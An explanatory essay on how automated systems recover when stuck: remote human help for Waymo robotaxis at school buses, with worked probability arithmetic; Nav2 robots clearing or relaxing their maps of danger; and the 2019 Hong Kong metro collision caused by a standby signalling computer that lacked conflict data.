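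Electrek describes a pattern in which the car gets stuck, a human takes over and the human crashes it. Crash reports leave out the remote interventions that went well, so Electrek's point that every intervention in them ended in a collision is true by definition. Three crashes could be a high rate or a very low one, depending on how often remote staff intervene. Markey asked seven companies, including Tesla and Waymo, for that figure, and none would tell him, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. The Tesla reports show that remote driving can cause a collision even at walking pace, but not how often it does or whether the cars' own obstacle detection was still able to intervene.

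Waymo has one function that comes close to remote driving, in which a specially trained agent can prompt a stuck car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to leave a traffic lane. The company told Markey that it had never used this outside training. Restricting speed and steering this way limits the damage a mistaken operator can do, but it would not have helped much in Austin, where the car should have stayed stopped.

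### How much a "No" should change the car's mind

Suppose that a car is 90% sure a bus's signals are active, and that remote agents answer the question correctly 95% of the time, whichever answer is right. (These figures are for illustration and are not Waymo's.) Over 1,000 such stops, the signals are active 900 times and inactive 100 times. Agents wrongly answer "No" at 45 of the 900 active buses and rightly answer "No" at 95 of the 100 inactive ones. The car therefore hears "No" 140 times, and in 45 of those cases the signals are on:

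P(active | "No") = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 32%

The answer lowers the chance that the bus has its signals on from 90% to 32%. But a car that treats the answer as final acts as if the chance were zero, and over the 1,000 stops it would drive past 45 buses with their signals on. Even though the remote operator is right 95% of the time, many of the disagreements are the operator's mistakes, because the car had only a 10% chance of being wrong in the first place.

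Even 32% may be too low. The car requests help only with scenes it can't interpret reliably, and those scenes are probably harder for people too. Samani and Atkeson warn that a reliability estimate for a language model holds only for the kinds of inputs that produced it, and the same applies to human agents. If the agents are right 80% of the time on the difficult scenes, the chance that the signals are on after a "No" is 69%. The calculation also assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent of the car's, which is doubtful when both depend on the same cameras.

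The opposite error is also possible, because the car's 90% might be overconfident. If the signals are active in only half of the cases in which the car reports 90%, a "No" from an agent who is right 95% of the time lowers the chance that they are active to 5%. The proper weight for a human answer therefore depends on how often the car and the agent have each been right about this kind of question. Waymo presumably has records of this but has not published them.

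### Designs that keep the car's own evidence

One remedy is to let the car move only after a second agent also answers "No". If the two agents' mistakes are independent, the second "No" lowers the chance that the signals are on from 32% to 2.4%, and the car would pass about two active buses in 1,000 stops instead of 45. But two people who look at the same blurred picture are likely to make the same mistake. If half of each agent's errors come from video that would mislead anyone, the second "No" lowers the chance only to about 20%, and the car would still pass 23 active buses in 1,000 stops.

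A second opinion is therefore much more useful when it is based on different evidence. School Bus Fleet mentions a commercial product that lets buses send warnings to approaching drivers. If a bus transmitted the state of its stop arms to a robotaxi, the signal would not depend on glare, camera angle or anyone's attention, though it could fail in other ways and would help only where buses carried the equipment.

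An answer that lets the car move should also have to be more reliable than one that keeps it stopped. Suppose that passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. Then the car should move only if the chance that the signals are on is below about 0.1%. If that chance starts at 90%, a single "No" is enough only if the agent is wrong less than once in 9,000 questions of this kind. A "Yes" doesn't need to be that reliable, because the car is already stopped and a mistaken "Yes" only makes it wait longer.

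Under these assumptions, three independent "no" answers from agents who are right 95% of the time still leave the chance at 0.13%, which is not quite low enough. Collecting votes is the wrong approach for a school bus, because the uncertainty usually ends when the driver folds in the stop arms and drives off. The car can wait for that, and use the remote agent for the rare bus that has broken down with its lights on.

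If the car does set off, it should keep checking. Suppose it puts the chance that the stop arms are out at 32% after the agent's answer, and its cameras then get a clearer view of something ten times as likely with the arms out as with them folded. The chance goes back up to 83%, and the car should stop again. This works only if the software has kept its earlier estimate and treats the answer as one more piece of evidence. If the answer has set the chance to exactly zero, no later observation can raise it, because ten times zero is still zero. An engineer could get much of the benefit with a simple rule that the permission lapses whenever the car detects an extended stop arm.

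Better questions would also help. "Is this a school bus?" and "Are the stop arms folded in?" should be asked separately, because agents can get them wrong for different reasons. The agent should also be able to answer "I can't tell", which should count as a reason for the car to stay stopped. It might help to show the agent the car's confidence level, such as 90%, although some agents would then defer to it and their answers would add little.

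### When waiting for a human does harm

The case for giving people more authority is stronger than the Austin event suggests. Machines are sometimes wrong with high confidence, as Waymo's own recall shows. In autumn 2025, its planner treated driving past a school bus as the considerate choice. If a remote agent had been watching and told the car to stay put, a car designed to reject human instructions whenever its confidence was high would have rejected a correct one. A person must be able to overrule the machine, at least to stop the car or keep it stopped.

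Stopping can also cause problems, as it did during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. Lung and Carlson report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars because they couldn't handle the missing traffic lights. School Bus Fleet reports that hundreds of robotaxis froze and that they also blocked emergency vehicles. Neither account makes clear how many were waiting for a remote answer, so the event is better evidence of the problems stopped cars cause than of slow remote staff.

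It does expose a weakness in any design that relies on people to resolve doubts. Staffing may be adequate on an ordinary day only because cars get stuck at different times, whereas a power failure can leave them all needing help at once. If 300 cars request help together, 30 agents are on duty, and each answer takes 20 seconds, the last car waits more than three minutes. If every answer needs a second opinion, it waits nearly seven.

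The standard for letting the car move should therefore depend on what it is unsure about. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, the car can stop, let others go and creep across as it would at an all-way stop, braking again if it has misjudged the traffic. Requiring two human opinions first would add little safety and could hold up an ambulance. A school bus calls for more patience because the wait is usually short and a mistake may involve a child whom neither the car nor the agent can see.

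Sometimes a person at the scene has the best view. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that a police officer, not a remote agent, moved the Waymo that had blocked an ambulance near the Austin shooting. Tesla argues that remote driving lets it move a car promptly from a bad position without waiting for emergency workers. That argument is reasonable for a car on a railway crossing, but much less persuasive for one stopped on a quiet dead-end road, where the main drawback of sending a technician is the delay.

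The Austin school district wanted a different kind of override. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when school buses were running, but Waymo refused. Koopman suggests milder measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Either would have lowered the risk before anyone understood why the cars were passing buses, which matters because there may be several causes. Waymo's reluctance is understandable, since a full withdrawal would have removed more than eight hours of service every school day, but that does not justify leaving the decision to Waymo alone.

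### Who may release a stopped car

Two papers from 2026 discuss what should happen when an automated car has stopped because it cannot continue. Their arguments about releasing a stopped car also apply to the Austin case, although neither paper is about school buses and the Austin car had stopped to obey the law rather than because of a fault.

The European Union's rule on leaving a minimal risk condition, in the wording that Kröger and Brettin quote, asks for confirmation from the car's self-checks "or/and" from a human operator. The choice of conjunction makes a large difference. With "or", a remote agent's word is enough to release the car even if its own checks disagree. With "and", the same disagreement keeps it stopped. An "and" rule would have held the Austin car in place if its cameras were still detecting the stop arms. (The European rules do not apply in Texas.)

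An "and" rule would also strand cars whose own checks are faulty, which is presumably why German law, as Kröger and Brettin describe it, ultimately lets the operator deactivate the automated system. Before that, in both Germany and Switzerland, the car usually proposes one or more manoeuvres, and the operator checks them and accepts or chooses one. This is better than asking the operator a yes-or-no question about the scene, because the operator approves a particular movement that the planner has already compared with its map and tracked objects. It still depends on the planner retaining its uncertainty about the scene, because a car that has just accepted that a bus is inactive will propose driving past it.

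Kröger and Brettin consider operator errors rather likely, though they expect fewer as operators gain experience. One person may have to supervise several vehicles, with long quiet periods and then a sudden demand for a decision, sometimes from incomplete data. Better staffing might help, but the Austin error should not be blamed on overseas workers, because the agent who answered "No" was in Michigan. Markey's report criticised Waymo for using remote staff abroad, many of them without a US driving licence.

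Brettin and colleagues consider a different failure, in which the connection drops while a human is guiding the car. In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site it was not built to handle and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the link fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system is outside the conditions its own emergency manoeuvre was designed for. The car might hit a worker or another vehicle.

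Companies usually decide where to allow remote operation based on the quality of the mobile network. Brettin and colleagues argue that no one can guarantee a connection well enough for this. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still bring itself to an adequate stop without help, using a dedicated onboard system. They work through an example but do not test the idea on a road.

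The proposal would be valuable for Tesla's kind of remote driving, where a lost connection leaves nobody steering, but it would not have prevented the Austin passing. That car had a working connection and could have stopped again at any moment, but the remote answer it had accepted gave it no reason to. Safe remote operation needs an onboard system that can stop the car if the connection to the human is lost, and that keeps weighing the evidence after the human answers, in case the answer is wrong.

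### The child in Santa Monica

Eleven days after the Austin event, a remote agent gave a Waymo car what seems to have been a sensible instruction to move. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a collision near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8.30 am on 23 January. An empty Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, past a queue of cars facing the other way. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue and crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her. She fell, got up and walked to the curb.

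The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent, again in Novi, called emergency services and later directed the car to the curb north of the crash site, where it waited for the police. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

In Santa Monica, the girl had walked away from the car before the agent told it to move. It was therefore very unlikely that anyone was under the car, so clearing a lane outside a school could justify moving it, even though the benefit was modest. In Austin, the bus's stop arms were still out, so the car still had a reason to stay. The NTSB has not reported what the Santa Monica agent checked before giving directions, and one good outcome is little evidence that the procedure is reliable. NHTSA's investigation will cover both Waymo's response after the impact and the car's behaviour in school zones.

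The Santa Monica collision also shows the limits of a reassurance in Waymo's recall filing, which states that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remain fully functional while a car drives past a stopped school bus. According to Waymo, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo's model suggests that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the lower speed is a real benefit, but the car still hit her. Children can step out from behind a school bus just as suddenly, so a car needs to stay stopped even if it can detect them and brake quickly.

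## Recovery behaviours that erase or relax a mobile robot's map of danger

A stuck warehouse robot usually has to try to free itself before getting human help. One common method is to delete the obstacles from its map and plan again. This often works because the map accumulates obstacles that have moved away or never existed, but it also deletes obstacles that are still there.

Many of these robots run Nav2, the navigation software for ROS 2, which is the second generation of the Robot Operating System, an open-source framework. *The Marathon 2* (Macenski, Martín and colleagues, 2020) presented Nav2 as the successor to the original ROS navigation software, which appeared in 2010. In the paper's tests, two robots running Nav2 covered a total of 37.4 miles among students on a campus.

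Nav2 records danger in costmaps, grids around the robot in which each cell holds the cost of entering it. The planner uses a global costmap to choose a route. A controller then uses a local costmap of the area near the robot to turn the route into wheel speeds. Each costmap combines several layers. A static layer holds the building's map, an obstacle layer holds what the sensors have detected, and an inflation layer adds a margin of cost around each obstacle. Engineers can add other layers, such as one that marks keepout zones, which the robot must not enter.

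### What a stuck robot does, step by step

A behaviour tree sets the order in which Nav2 tries actions and what it does when one fails. According to Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough*, the default tree plans a new path about once a second while the robot drives. When something goes wrong, it works through the following steps.

| Step | Trigger | What the robot does | Risk knowledge it keeps |
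|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner finds no path | Clears the global costmap and plans once more | The local costmap, the building's map and new scans |
| 2 | The controller cannot follow the path | Clears the local costmap and tries once more | The global costmap and new scans |
| 3 | Step 1 or 2 did not help | Clears both costmaps | The building's map and new scans |
| 4 | Navigation fails again | Turns 90 degrees on the spot | Both costmaps, as rebuilt since the last clear |
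| 5 | Navigation fails again | Waits five seconds | The same, with newer scans |
| 6 | Navigation fails again | Backs up 30 cm at 15 cm per second | The same, often with a poor view behind |

Before clearing anything, the tree checks the error code to see whether a recovery could help. After each of the last four steps, the robot tries to navigate again, and a new goal interrupts the sequence at any point. The tree allows six of these system-level recoveries before it reports failure, enough to go through those four steps one and a half times. Step 1 also runs again each time the robot retries planning. If the planner keeps failing, the tree can therefore clear the global costmap nine times before it gives up, seven times in step 1 and twice in step 3.

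Nav2's *Navigate To Pose* gives the same order and explains that the retries allow time for temporary problems, such as a crowd or a brief sensor failure, to resolve. Macenski and colleagues describe a convention of trying conservative recoveries before aggressive ones. They intended clearing the map for perception failures, spinning for a robot that seems hemmed in, and waiting to let people walk past.

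The order makes sense if "conservative" means that the robot moves as little as possible. But clearing loses more information about danger than any other step on the list, because it discards every detected obstacle that the sensors can't detect again from where the robot stands. Waiting discards nothing and adds five seconds of fresh scans, yet the default tree clears both costmaps before it waits.

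### Which layers survive a clear

The default tree uses a full clear, which "clears all layers", according to Nav2's reference pages for Kilted, the 2025 release. Nav2 also offers a regional clear, which resets the area outside a chosen box to the building's map. The regional clear affects only layers that Nav2's software has marked as clearable.

After a full clear, the walls return to the costmap because the static layer can reload them from its source, which Nav2's *Static Layer Parameters* says is a map server or the robot's own mapping software. Detected obstacles have no stored original, so the robot must sense them again. In *ClearEntireCostmap returns before all costmap layer include valid data*, Nav2 user schupf2 reported that on Humble, the 2022 release, the clearing command finished before any new laser scan had reached the obstacle layer. Until a scan arrived, the costmap showed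 all space outside the building's map as free, even where an obstacle stood in plain view. A planner that ran at that moment could send the robot straight through the obstacle. The next scan restores a visible obstacle, but one outside the sensors' view stays off the map until the robot senses it again.

Nav2's *Keepout Filter Parameters* describes a filter that enforces keepout zones by copying a mask, in effect a second map showing the forbidden areas, into the costmap. Clearing the costmap leaves the mask intact. But the description of the full clear makes no exception for keepout zones, so the robot avoids them on its next plan only if the filter has copied the mask back by then. An engineer can check this on a parked robot by clearing the costmap and immediately requesting a path across a zone. The check is worth doing before the first delivery if nothing else keeps the robot from a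 stairwell.

Even when a keepout zone is intact, the robot's edges may cross into it. The inflation layer does not normally apply to keepout zones, so some planners keep only the robot's centre outside. Engineers can fix this by adding a second inflation layer.

A keepout zone may also be missing from one of the two costmaps. Chae, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to Nav2*, built a system that turns an operator's written instructions into keepout zones and other rules. They send the rules only to the global costmap and note that the controller is therefore not bound by them. A robot that steers around a box, or backs away from one, could enter a forbidden zone even if neither costmap has been cleared.

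In Lyrical, the 2026 release, Nav2's clearing command accepts a list of layers, so an engineer can delete detected obstacles without deleting the keepout zones. The command still clears every layer if it isn't given a list, and the default behaviour tree doesn't provide one.

The recovery in the original ROS already allowed selective clearing. It cleared only the layers that engineers named in its settings, though the settings could be hard to get right. In *Stop clearing recovery behaviour on some costmap layers*, a ROS user describes a custom layer whose costs disappeared whenever the costmap grew and the recovery reset it to the building's map. Neither switching recoveries off in the settings nor changing the clearing distance to 10 metres preserved the costs.

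### Backing up, and the check on the motors

Nav2's back-up behaviour checks for collisions by default, but the setting disable_collision_checks turns the check off. An engineer might use it because a robot whose outline already overlaps a phantom obstacle fails the check before it moves, and so can't back away.

The check is only as reliable as the costmap it uses. If the controller keeps failing, the behaviour tree clears the local costmap again just before the robot reverses, so the map of the area behind the robot contains only what the sensors have detected since then, which may be very little. Wimble Robotics' *Nav2 Backup Behavior* warns that robots can often observe less when they reverse than when they drive forward, and advises engineers to set the distance and speed according to what the robot can sense and how fast it can stop. For example, a laser scanner that covers 270 degrees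 has a 90-degree blind spot, which engineers usually point backwards.

Nav2 has a safety filter, the Collision Monitor, which the handbook *nav2 deep dive* describes as an independent component that reads the sensors and can veto velocity commands. Clearing the costmap doesn't weaken it, because it works from the sensors and not from the costmap. This also means it can't veto a move towards an obstacle that no sensor currently detects, or into a keepout zone that exists only on a map.

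### An obstacle in the blind spot

The default recovery steps could drive a robot into something it had already seen, as in this invented example. A warehouse robot has a laser that scans 20 cm above the floor and a camera that covers the floor from 50 cm to 3 metres ahead. The forks of a pallet truck, 10 cm high, stick out across most of an aisle. The camera detects them from 2 metres away, both costmaps record them, and the planner chooses a route through the gap beside them. Then a worker parks a trolley in the gap, and the robot stops with the forks 40 cm in front of it. Neither sensor can now detect the forks, because they are below the laser's scan and too close for the camera.

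The planner finds no path, so the behaviour tree clears the global costmap. The laser soon puts the trolley back on the map, but nothing puts the forks back, and the planner's next path goes straight over them. The local costmap still contains the forks, so the controller can't follow the path. The tree then clears the local costmap as well, and the robot sets off at 20 cm per second. The Collision Monitor has no reading that would trigger a stop, and the robot hits the forks two seconds later.

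Backing up 30 cm would have put the forks 70 cm away and back in the camera's view. But backing up comes last in the default order, and this robot never gets that far because clearing the map appears to have solved the problem. If the behaviour tree had first reversed the robot over the ground it had just crossed and then cleared the map, the robot would have detected the forks again before planning a new path.

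### Why robots need to forget some obstacles

A robot that never cleared its map would also be a poor design. If 19 of every 20 jams came from phantom obstacles, clearing the map would free the robot 19 times for each time it erased a real obstacle. A robot that couldn't clear its map would need a technician for all 20 jams.

Phantoms can arise when a person walks through the scene and leaves a trail of occupied cells on the map. The robot erases these cells only when a laser beam passes through the same space and finds it empty. Macenski and colleagues note that newer scanners with only a few, widely spaced beams no longer clear the cells effectively. They used a map layer in which each detection expires after a while. This removes the trail without a recovery behaviour, but it would also remove the pallet forks if the robot waited beside them for long enough.

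Dust can also create false obstacles on the map. *[Nav2] Denoise Layer for particles filtering on maps* introduced a layer that removes small isolated groups of occupied cells, up to a size the engineer chooses. This is more selective than clearing everything, but a size limit high enough to remove all the dust might also remove a chair leg.

Errors in a robot's estimate of its own position can put real obstacles in the wrong place on its map. Borse, Viehmann and colleagues (2024), in *A ROS 2-based Navigation and Simulation Stack for the Robotino*, ran small factory robots on a 6-by-12-metre field and repeated the runs in simulation. One real robot alone was about 1% slower than in simulation, but three together were about 16% slower. Borse and colleagues attributed most of the delay to extra recoveries, which they traced to less precise position estimates. They reported no collisions from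 these recoveries, but the result suggests that robots clear their maps and back up most often when their position estimates are least precise.

All this supports letting a robot delete recorded obstacles, but it supports deleting all of them at once less strongly. A more careful rule would delete an obstacle only when the sensors have a clear view of its cell and find it empty. It would remove the trail left by a pedestrian but keep the pallet forks. Phantom obstacles in a blind spot would remain, so the robot would sometimes have to move to where it could check them.

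### From erasing the map to loosening the limit

Team CoSTAR, which included NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, took another approach in two systems it used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the challenge for robots that explore mines, tunnels and caves. Radio links underground are poor, so operators often could not help a stuck robot.

The earlier one, built on ROS navigation software, had four recovery behaviours. Thakker, Alatur and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Off-road Navigation over Extreme Terrains with Perceptually-challenging Conditions*, list them:

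- The robot clears its map and builds a new one from scratch, which leaves it with only what it can sense from then on.
- It backtracks along its own path. This keeps a valuable piece of evidence, namely that the robot has already crossed this ground without harm.
- It moves "open loop", without correcting its course as it goes, in the direction with the greatest clearance. This uses the distance to obstacles and little else.
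- It follows a wall, which works even when the robot has lost its position on the map.

The third behaviour is the riskiest of the four because clearance is a poor guide to whether ground is safe. Water and mud contain no obstacles, but Thakker and colleagues report that both immobilised wheeled robots and made legged ones fall, though they do not connect these cases to a recovery behaviour.

Recoveries were frequent. At the challenge's Urban event, a wheeled Husky robot drove 5.98 km with 6.9 recoveries and 0.2 critical failures per kilometre. A four-legged Spot walked 2.85 km with 13.0 recoveries and 1.1 critical failures per kilometre. That makes about 78 recoveries and four critical failures between them, so most recoveries did not end a robot's run. The figures don't show which of the four behaviours the robots used, or whether any of the failures followed a recovery. (They may also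 contain an error. A third robot's rate of 0.16 recoveries per kilometre over 0.76 km comes to about an eighth of one recovery.)

The later system, *STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023), kept its map. It gave each cell a risk that combined the chance of a collision, the height of steps, the slope, possible holes and slippery ground. *STEP* also kept some phantom hazards off the map before they could cause a jam. When a robot turned a corner into a new room, floor that its laser had not yet reached looked like holes, so *STEP* recorded a hole only after the robot had a clear view of the spot from positions far enough apart.

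### How conditional value at risk works

The true risk of a cell is uncertain, so STEP needed one number to stand for a range of possible costs. It used conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes. A level α between 0 and 1 sets how many outcomes count as the worst: at level α, CVaR is the average cost over the worst 1 − α of them. In symbols, for an uncertain cost R,

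CVaR_α(R) = the minimum over z of { z + E[max(R − z, 0)] / (1 − α) }

where E is the average over all outcomes, and the best z is the cost at which the worst outcomes begin.

If a cell has ten equally likely costs, nine of 1 and one of 11, the ordinary average is 2. At level 0.1, CVaR is the average of the worst 90% of outcomes, the 11 and eight of the 1s, which is 19/9, or about 2.1. At level 0.9, the worst 10% is the 11 alone, so CVaR is 11. The formula gives the same value with z = 1, because only the 11 exceeds z, by 10, and 1 + (0.1 × 10)/0.1 = 11.

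If the planner may enter only cells with a CVaR below 5, it can use this cell at level 0.1 but must avoid it at level 0.9. The cell becomes off-limits at level 0.75, where the worst quarter of outcomes averages 5. Changing the level can make the robot take more or less risk without altering its map.

STEP calculates CVaR with a shortcut. It treats the risk factors as independent and normally distributed, so that a cell with mean cost μ and standard deviation σ has

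CVaR_α = μ + σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / (1 − α)

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The cell in the example has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. At level 0.9, the shortcut gives 2 + 3 × 1.755, or about 7.3, well short of the true 11. With a limit of 5 this makes no difference, but with a limit of 8 the planner would admit a cell that it should avoid. The shortcut understates dangers that are unlikely but severe, such as a hidden shaft.

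### How STEP escapes from a dangerous area

When cells over the limit surround a robot, STEP picks a nearby goal outside the dangerous area, choosing one whose straight-line path from the robot crosses as little of that area as possible. It then loosens the limit and gives the goal to the normal planners. If they still find no path, it loosens the limit further and tries again.

Suppose the CVaR limit is 5 and the only routes out have CVaRs of 7, 11 and 40. Raising the limit to 8 opens only the first. Clearing the map would make the planner treat all three as empty floor, and it might choose the route with a CVaR of 40 because it was slightly shorter. STEP's planner keeps the whole risk map and still tries to minimise risk, giving up only the requirement to stay below the original limit.

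Dixit and colleagues also describe loosening the system by lowering the level α step by step, which can lead to a different escape than raising the limit. Suppose the robot has two blocked cells, the earlier one with a one-in-ten chance of 11 and another whose outcome is always 6. Lowering α below 0.75 opens the first cell but never the second, whose CVaR is 6 at every level. Raising the limit to 7 while keeping α at 0.9 opens only the second. If 6 means a scraped bumper and 11 means a fall down a shaft, raising the limit is the better method, because lowering α gives less weight to the worst outcomes.

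A recovery behaviour that gradually relaxes a robot's limits on risk needs a point at which the robot stops and waits. Dixit and colleagues describe allowing "more and more risky behavior" but give no final limit. Without one, a robot on a ledge might eventually be allowed to drive off it. A team might reasonably accept that in a competition where nobody could reach a stranded robot, but the operator of a warehouse with people in it should not.

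STEP's other two recoveries bypass the planners. If a wheeled robot pitches too far forwards or backwards, it reverses slowly along the path that brought it there, relying on ground it has already crossed. If it is commanded to move but stays put, it turns its wheels in a figure-of-eight pattern to work itself loose, without consulting the risk map. This manoeuvre could be dangerous beside a drop, even if it is harmless in gravel.

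### What the field results show

The published evidence for these recoveries is limited. Dixit and colleagues tested the tilt recovery in an underground storage site in Kentucky by forcing a robot into a dangerous position on a pile of rubble, and the robot got itself out. They report no trial of the figure-of-eight movement or the stepwise loosening, and no success rate for any of the three recoveries.

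They did test ordinary planning thoroughly. In 50 simulations with random maps, higher levels of α produced longer paths over safer ground. The simulated robots always had exact position data. At the challenge's final event, the real robots planned safe paths through narrow corridors, a mock warehouse after an earthquake, and a small cave full of loose rock. These results support the risk map and the use of CVaR, but they don't show that a trapped robot gets out more safely by loosening its limit than by clearing its map, because nobody compared the two on the same jams.

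The case for loosening the limit therefore rests mainly on the reasoning that a robot with a record of the dangers around it can choose the smallest. That argument fails if the record is wrong. If the map showed the robot surrounded by holes that did not exist, the robot would repeatedly raise its limit to cross safe floor, when deleting the false holes would have been quicker and no more dangerous. Dixit and colleagues add that STEP does not predict the motion of objects, so its map could not help with falling debris or rubble that shifts under the robot.

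### Retreating to where the planner works

All the recoveries described so far begin when the robot is already in trouble. *A GP-based Robust Motion Planning Framework for Agile Autonomous Robot Navigation* (Mohammad, Higgins and Bezzo, 2024) presents one that begins earlier and uses the same model to predict trouble and to choose where to retreat.

Mohammad and colleagues' planner works in two stages. It finds a corridor of free space in less than a millisecond, then takes more than 100 milliseconds to compute a smooth trajectory inside it. The second stage sometimes fails, and trying it out at many future positions would take too long. They instead trained a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a value from similar past cases, to predict the probability of failure. It was trained on simulated drives through forests, and its inputs are how soon the robot would reach the edge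 of its free space at its present speed and how many sections the corridor has. The probability rises when the robot approaches a wall fast or when the corridor is long and winding.

As the robot drives, it adds up the estimated probabilities of planner failure at the positions it expects to pass through. Ten positions with a 35% chance of failure each, for example, give 3.5 expected failures. In the physical experiments, the robot stopped when the total exceeded 3. It then sampled points in the free space around it, used the model to estimate the chance of planner failure at each, and drove to the point with the lowest chance. A constraint kept it inside the free region on the way. Normal planning resumed from there.

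This recovery keeps the map and consults it at every stage. In 120 simulated runs through connected rooms, the planner succeeded more often with the recovery than without it. Mohammad and colleagues also describe two physical tests, one in which a wheeled robot met hidden obstacles around a corner and one in which a Spot robot met an unexpected dead end. Both robots crashed without the method and reached safety with it. These results are encouraging, but two cases are too few to establish a failure rate.

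The model predicts whether the planner will find a path, not whether that path is safe. If the stairwell zone is missing from the map, the top of the stairs appears as plenty of free space, so the model would rate it as an excellent place to retreat. Adding this method to a robot that also clears its costmap could make the robot less safe, because the areas with missing obstacles would look the easiest to plan in.

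### Practice in 2026

Nav2's current default tree still clears the costmap before it tries anything else. Alliander, a Dutch energy network company, has changed its version so that the robot responds to a planning failure by waiting two seconds and planning again, up to 20 times. The map stays intact during these retries, which can take 40 seconds or more, long enough for most people to walk past. However, a phantom obstacle can delay the robot for just as long.

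Chae and colleagues built a system that can relax a single restriction and leave everything else in place. An operator can specify that a passage is normally closed but opens during a fire alarm. When the alarm sounds, the software removes that keepout zone from the costmap and keeps every obstacle that the sensors have detected. On a small physical robot, opening the passage cut the average trip from 46.3 to 26.6 seconds. The system lifts the restriction under a condition that someone specified in advance, whereas clearing the costmap removes restrictions because the robot is stuck.

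They also compared their keepout zones with Nav2's own on Humble. Both kept the robot out, let it through after the zone was released, and kept it out again once the zone was restored, but the tests did not include clearing the costmap mid-trip. Some restrictions never reached the map. Four language models each translated 150 instructions, and the software accepted 40 incorrect translations in total, six of which left out a keepout zone or a rule to stay away from people.

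## The standby signalling computer that lacked conflict data in Hong Kong

A backup can also lack information about risks because engineers deliberately left it out. In Hong Kong in 2019, a standby computer took control of part of a metro line without the data used to keep two trains off the same crossover, and two trains collided.

The system used conventional software and automatic train control, with no language model or learned planner. Its signalling computers applied fixed rules to records of tracks and trains, so the mechanism is easier to follow than in a robotaxi. The main computers had conflict data that their fallback lacked.

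Two investigations agree on the cause. The Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), which regulates railway safety in Hong Kong, carried out one and reported it in *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019). MTR Corporation, the metro's operator, appointed a panel led by two of its own directors to carry out the other. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019) contains both reports.

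### The drill on 18 March

On 18 March 2019, with no passengers on the Tsuen Wan Line, MTR rehearsed a failure of the line's new signalling computers. It ran 34 trains to imitate the morning peak. At about 2.34 am, staff switched off the primary computer and then its first backup, and a third computer, Computer C, took over. As the designers intended, every train lost its route and stopped. A controller in the operations centre then had to send each train a "Depart" command.

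At 2:41:32, the controller sent that command to a train at platform 2 of Central station, and Computer C set a route for it to Admiralty, the next station. At 2:43:53, the controller lifted the fixed order of platforms at Central, a routine step that let the system send a waiting train into the empty platform 1. Eight seconds later, Computer C set conflicting routes over the crossover outside the station and signalled that the way was clear, and both trains set off automatically.

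The incoming train, travelling at 19 km/h, hit the outgoing one, which was travelling at 31 km/h. The incoming train's driver had seen the other train and pressed the emergency stop, but too late. The collision damaged three cars of the outgoing train and derailed part of the incoming one, and one driver grazed a knee.

### How the system gives a train permission to move

The line's older signalling divides the track into fixed sections and allows only one train in each at a time. In the new system, each train radios its position and speed to a zone controller, a computer responsible for a stretch of line. The controller calculates a safe distance from the train ahead and sends back a limit the train may not pass. This limit moves with the train ahead, so trains can run closer together.

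A crossover is a piece of track that links two parallel lines. Two trains approaching it from different tracks can collide even if neither has a train ahead of it on its own track, so a safe following distance alone does not prevent this. The controller therefore treats the crossover as a conflict zone, which only one train may use at a time.

The record for each zone holds fixed data, such as the zone's identity and the number of paths through it. It also holds changing data, including how many objects are in the zone, which train and route are using it, and whether it overlaps with an object that is not in radio contact. At Central, a complete record would have shown that the outgoing train's route already used the crossover, and the controller should have made the incoming train wait.

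### Why Computer C did not have the record

Signalling systems usually have two computers, a primary (A) and a hot standby (B) that stays synchronised with it. MTR's contract required a third (C) so that service could resume quickly if both failed. The contractor, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, put Computer C in a different station with its own power supply. It was a "warm" standby that received only part of the other computers' data.

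Until mid-2017, Computer C received the full update from the active computer. Corrupted data that made A and B fail could therefore make C fail too, which engineers call a common mode failure. The contractor had to avoid this under its contract, so it changed the software in July 2017. The active computer still updated C every 100 milliseconds, but left out six kinds of route data, including the conflict zones and the control of points and signals.

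Computer C should have rebuilt the conflict records when it took over. It had the fixed data in its own database and could get the changing data from trackside equipment. A subroutine should then have merged the two, but a programming error kept it from running. Computer C's working data therefore did not include the crossover at Central as a conflict zone. The automatic train protection should have kept the second train out, but it depended on the same data and also failed.

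The missing data led to a collision because the software also failed to stop Computer C from taking control without its conflict records. A diagram in the report by MTR's panel labels those records "Empty", and the software evidently treated the absence of a recorded conflict as permission to proceed. A robot makes the same mistake if it clears its costmap and treats every unscanned cell as free floor.

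### What the tests missed

The contractor's design documents listed some data that the active computer would not copy to Computer C, such as route requests and limits on movement, but left conflict zones off the list, so nobody wrote a test for rebuilding them. The contractor had run many simulations of the software that all three computers shared, and did not repeat them on Computer C. This saved effort, but the software behaved differently on Computer C because it had to rebuild data that Computer B received ready-made.

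From October 2018, the contractor's safety documents allowed handovers to Computer C with any number of trains at minimum spacing. In January 2019, the line ran a test with 30 trains and C on standby. EMSD found no comprehensive simulation or site test that covered conflicting routes with both Computers A and B failed. MTR's panel noted that two trains were enough for a collision, and that running 34 only made a collision more likely.

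After the crash, investigators reproduced the conflict on simulators in Hong Kong and at the contractor's software centre in Toronto, using the same version of the software. Simulator tests could therefore detect the fault, provided that someone chose the right scenario.

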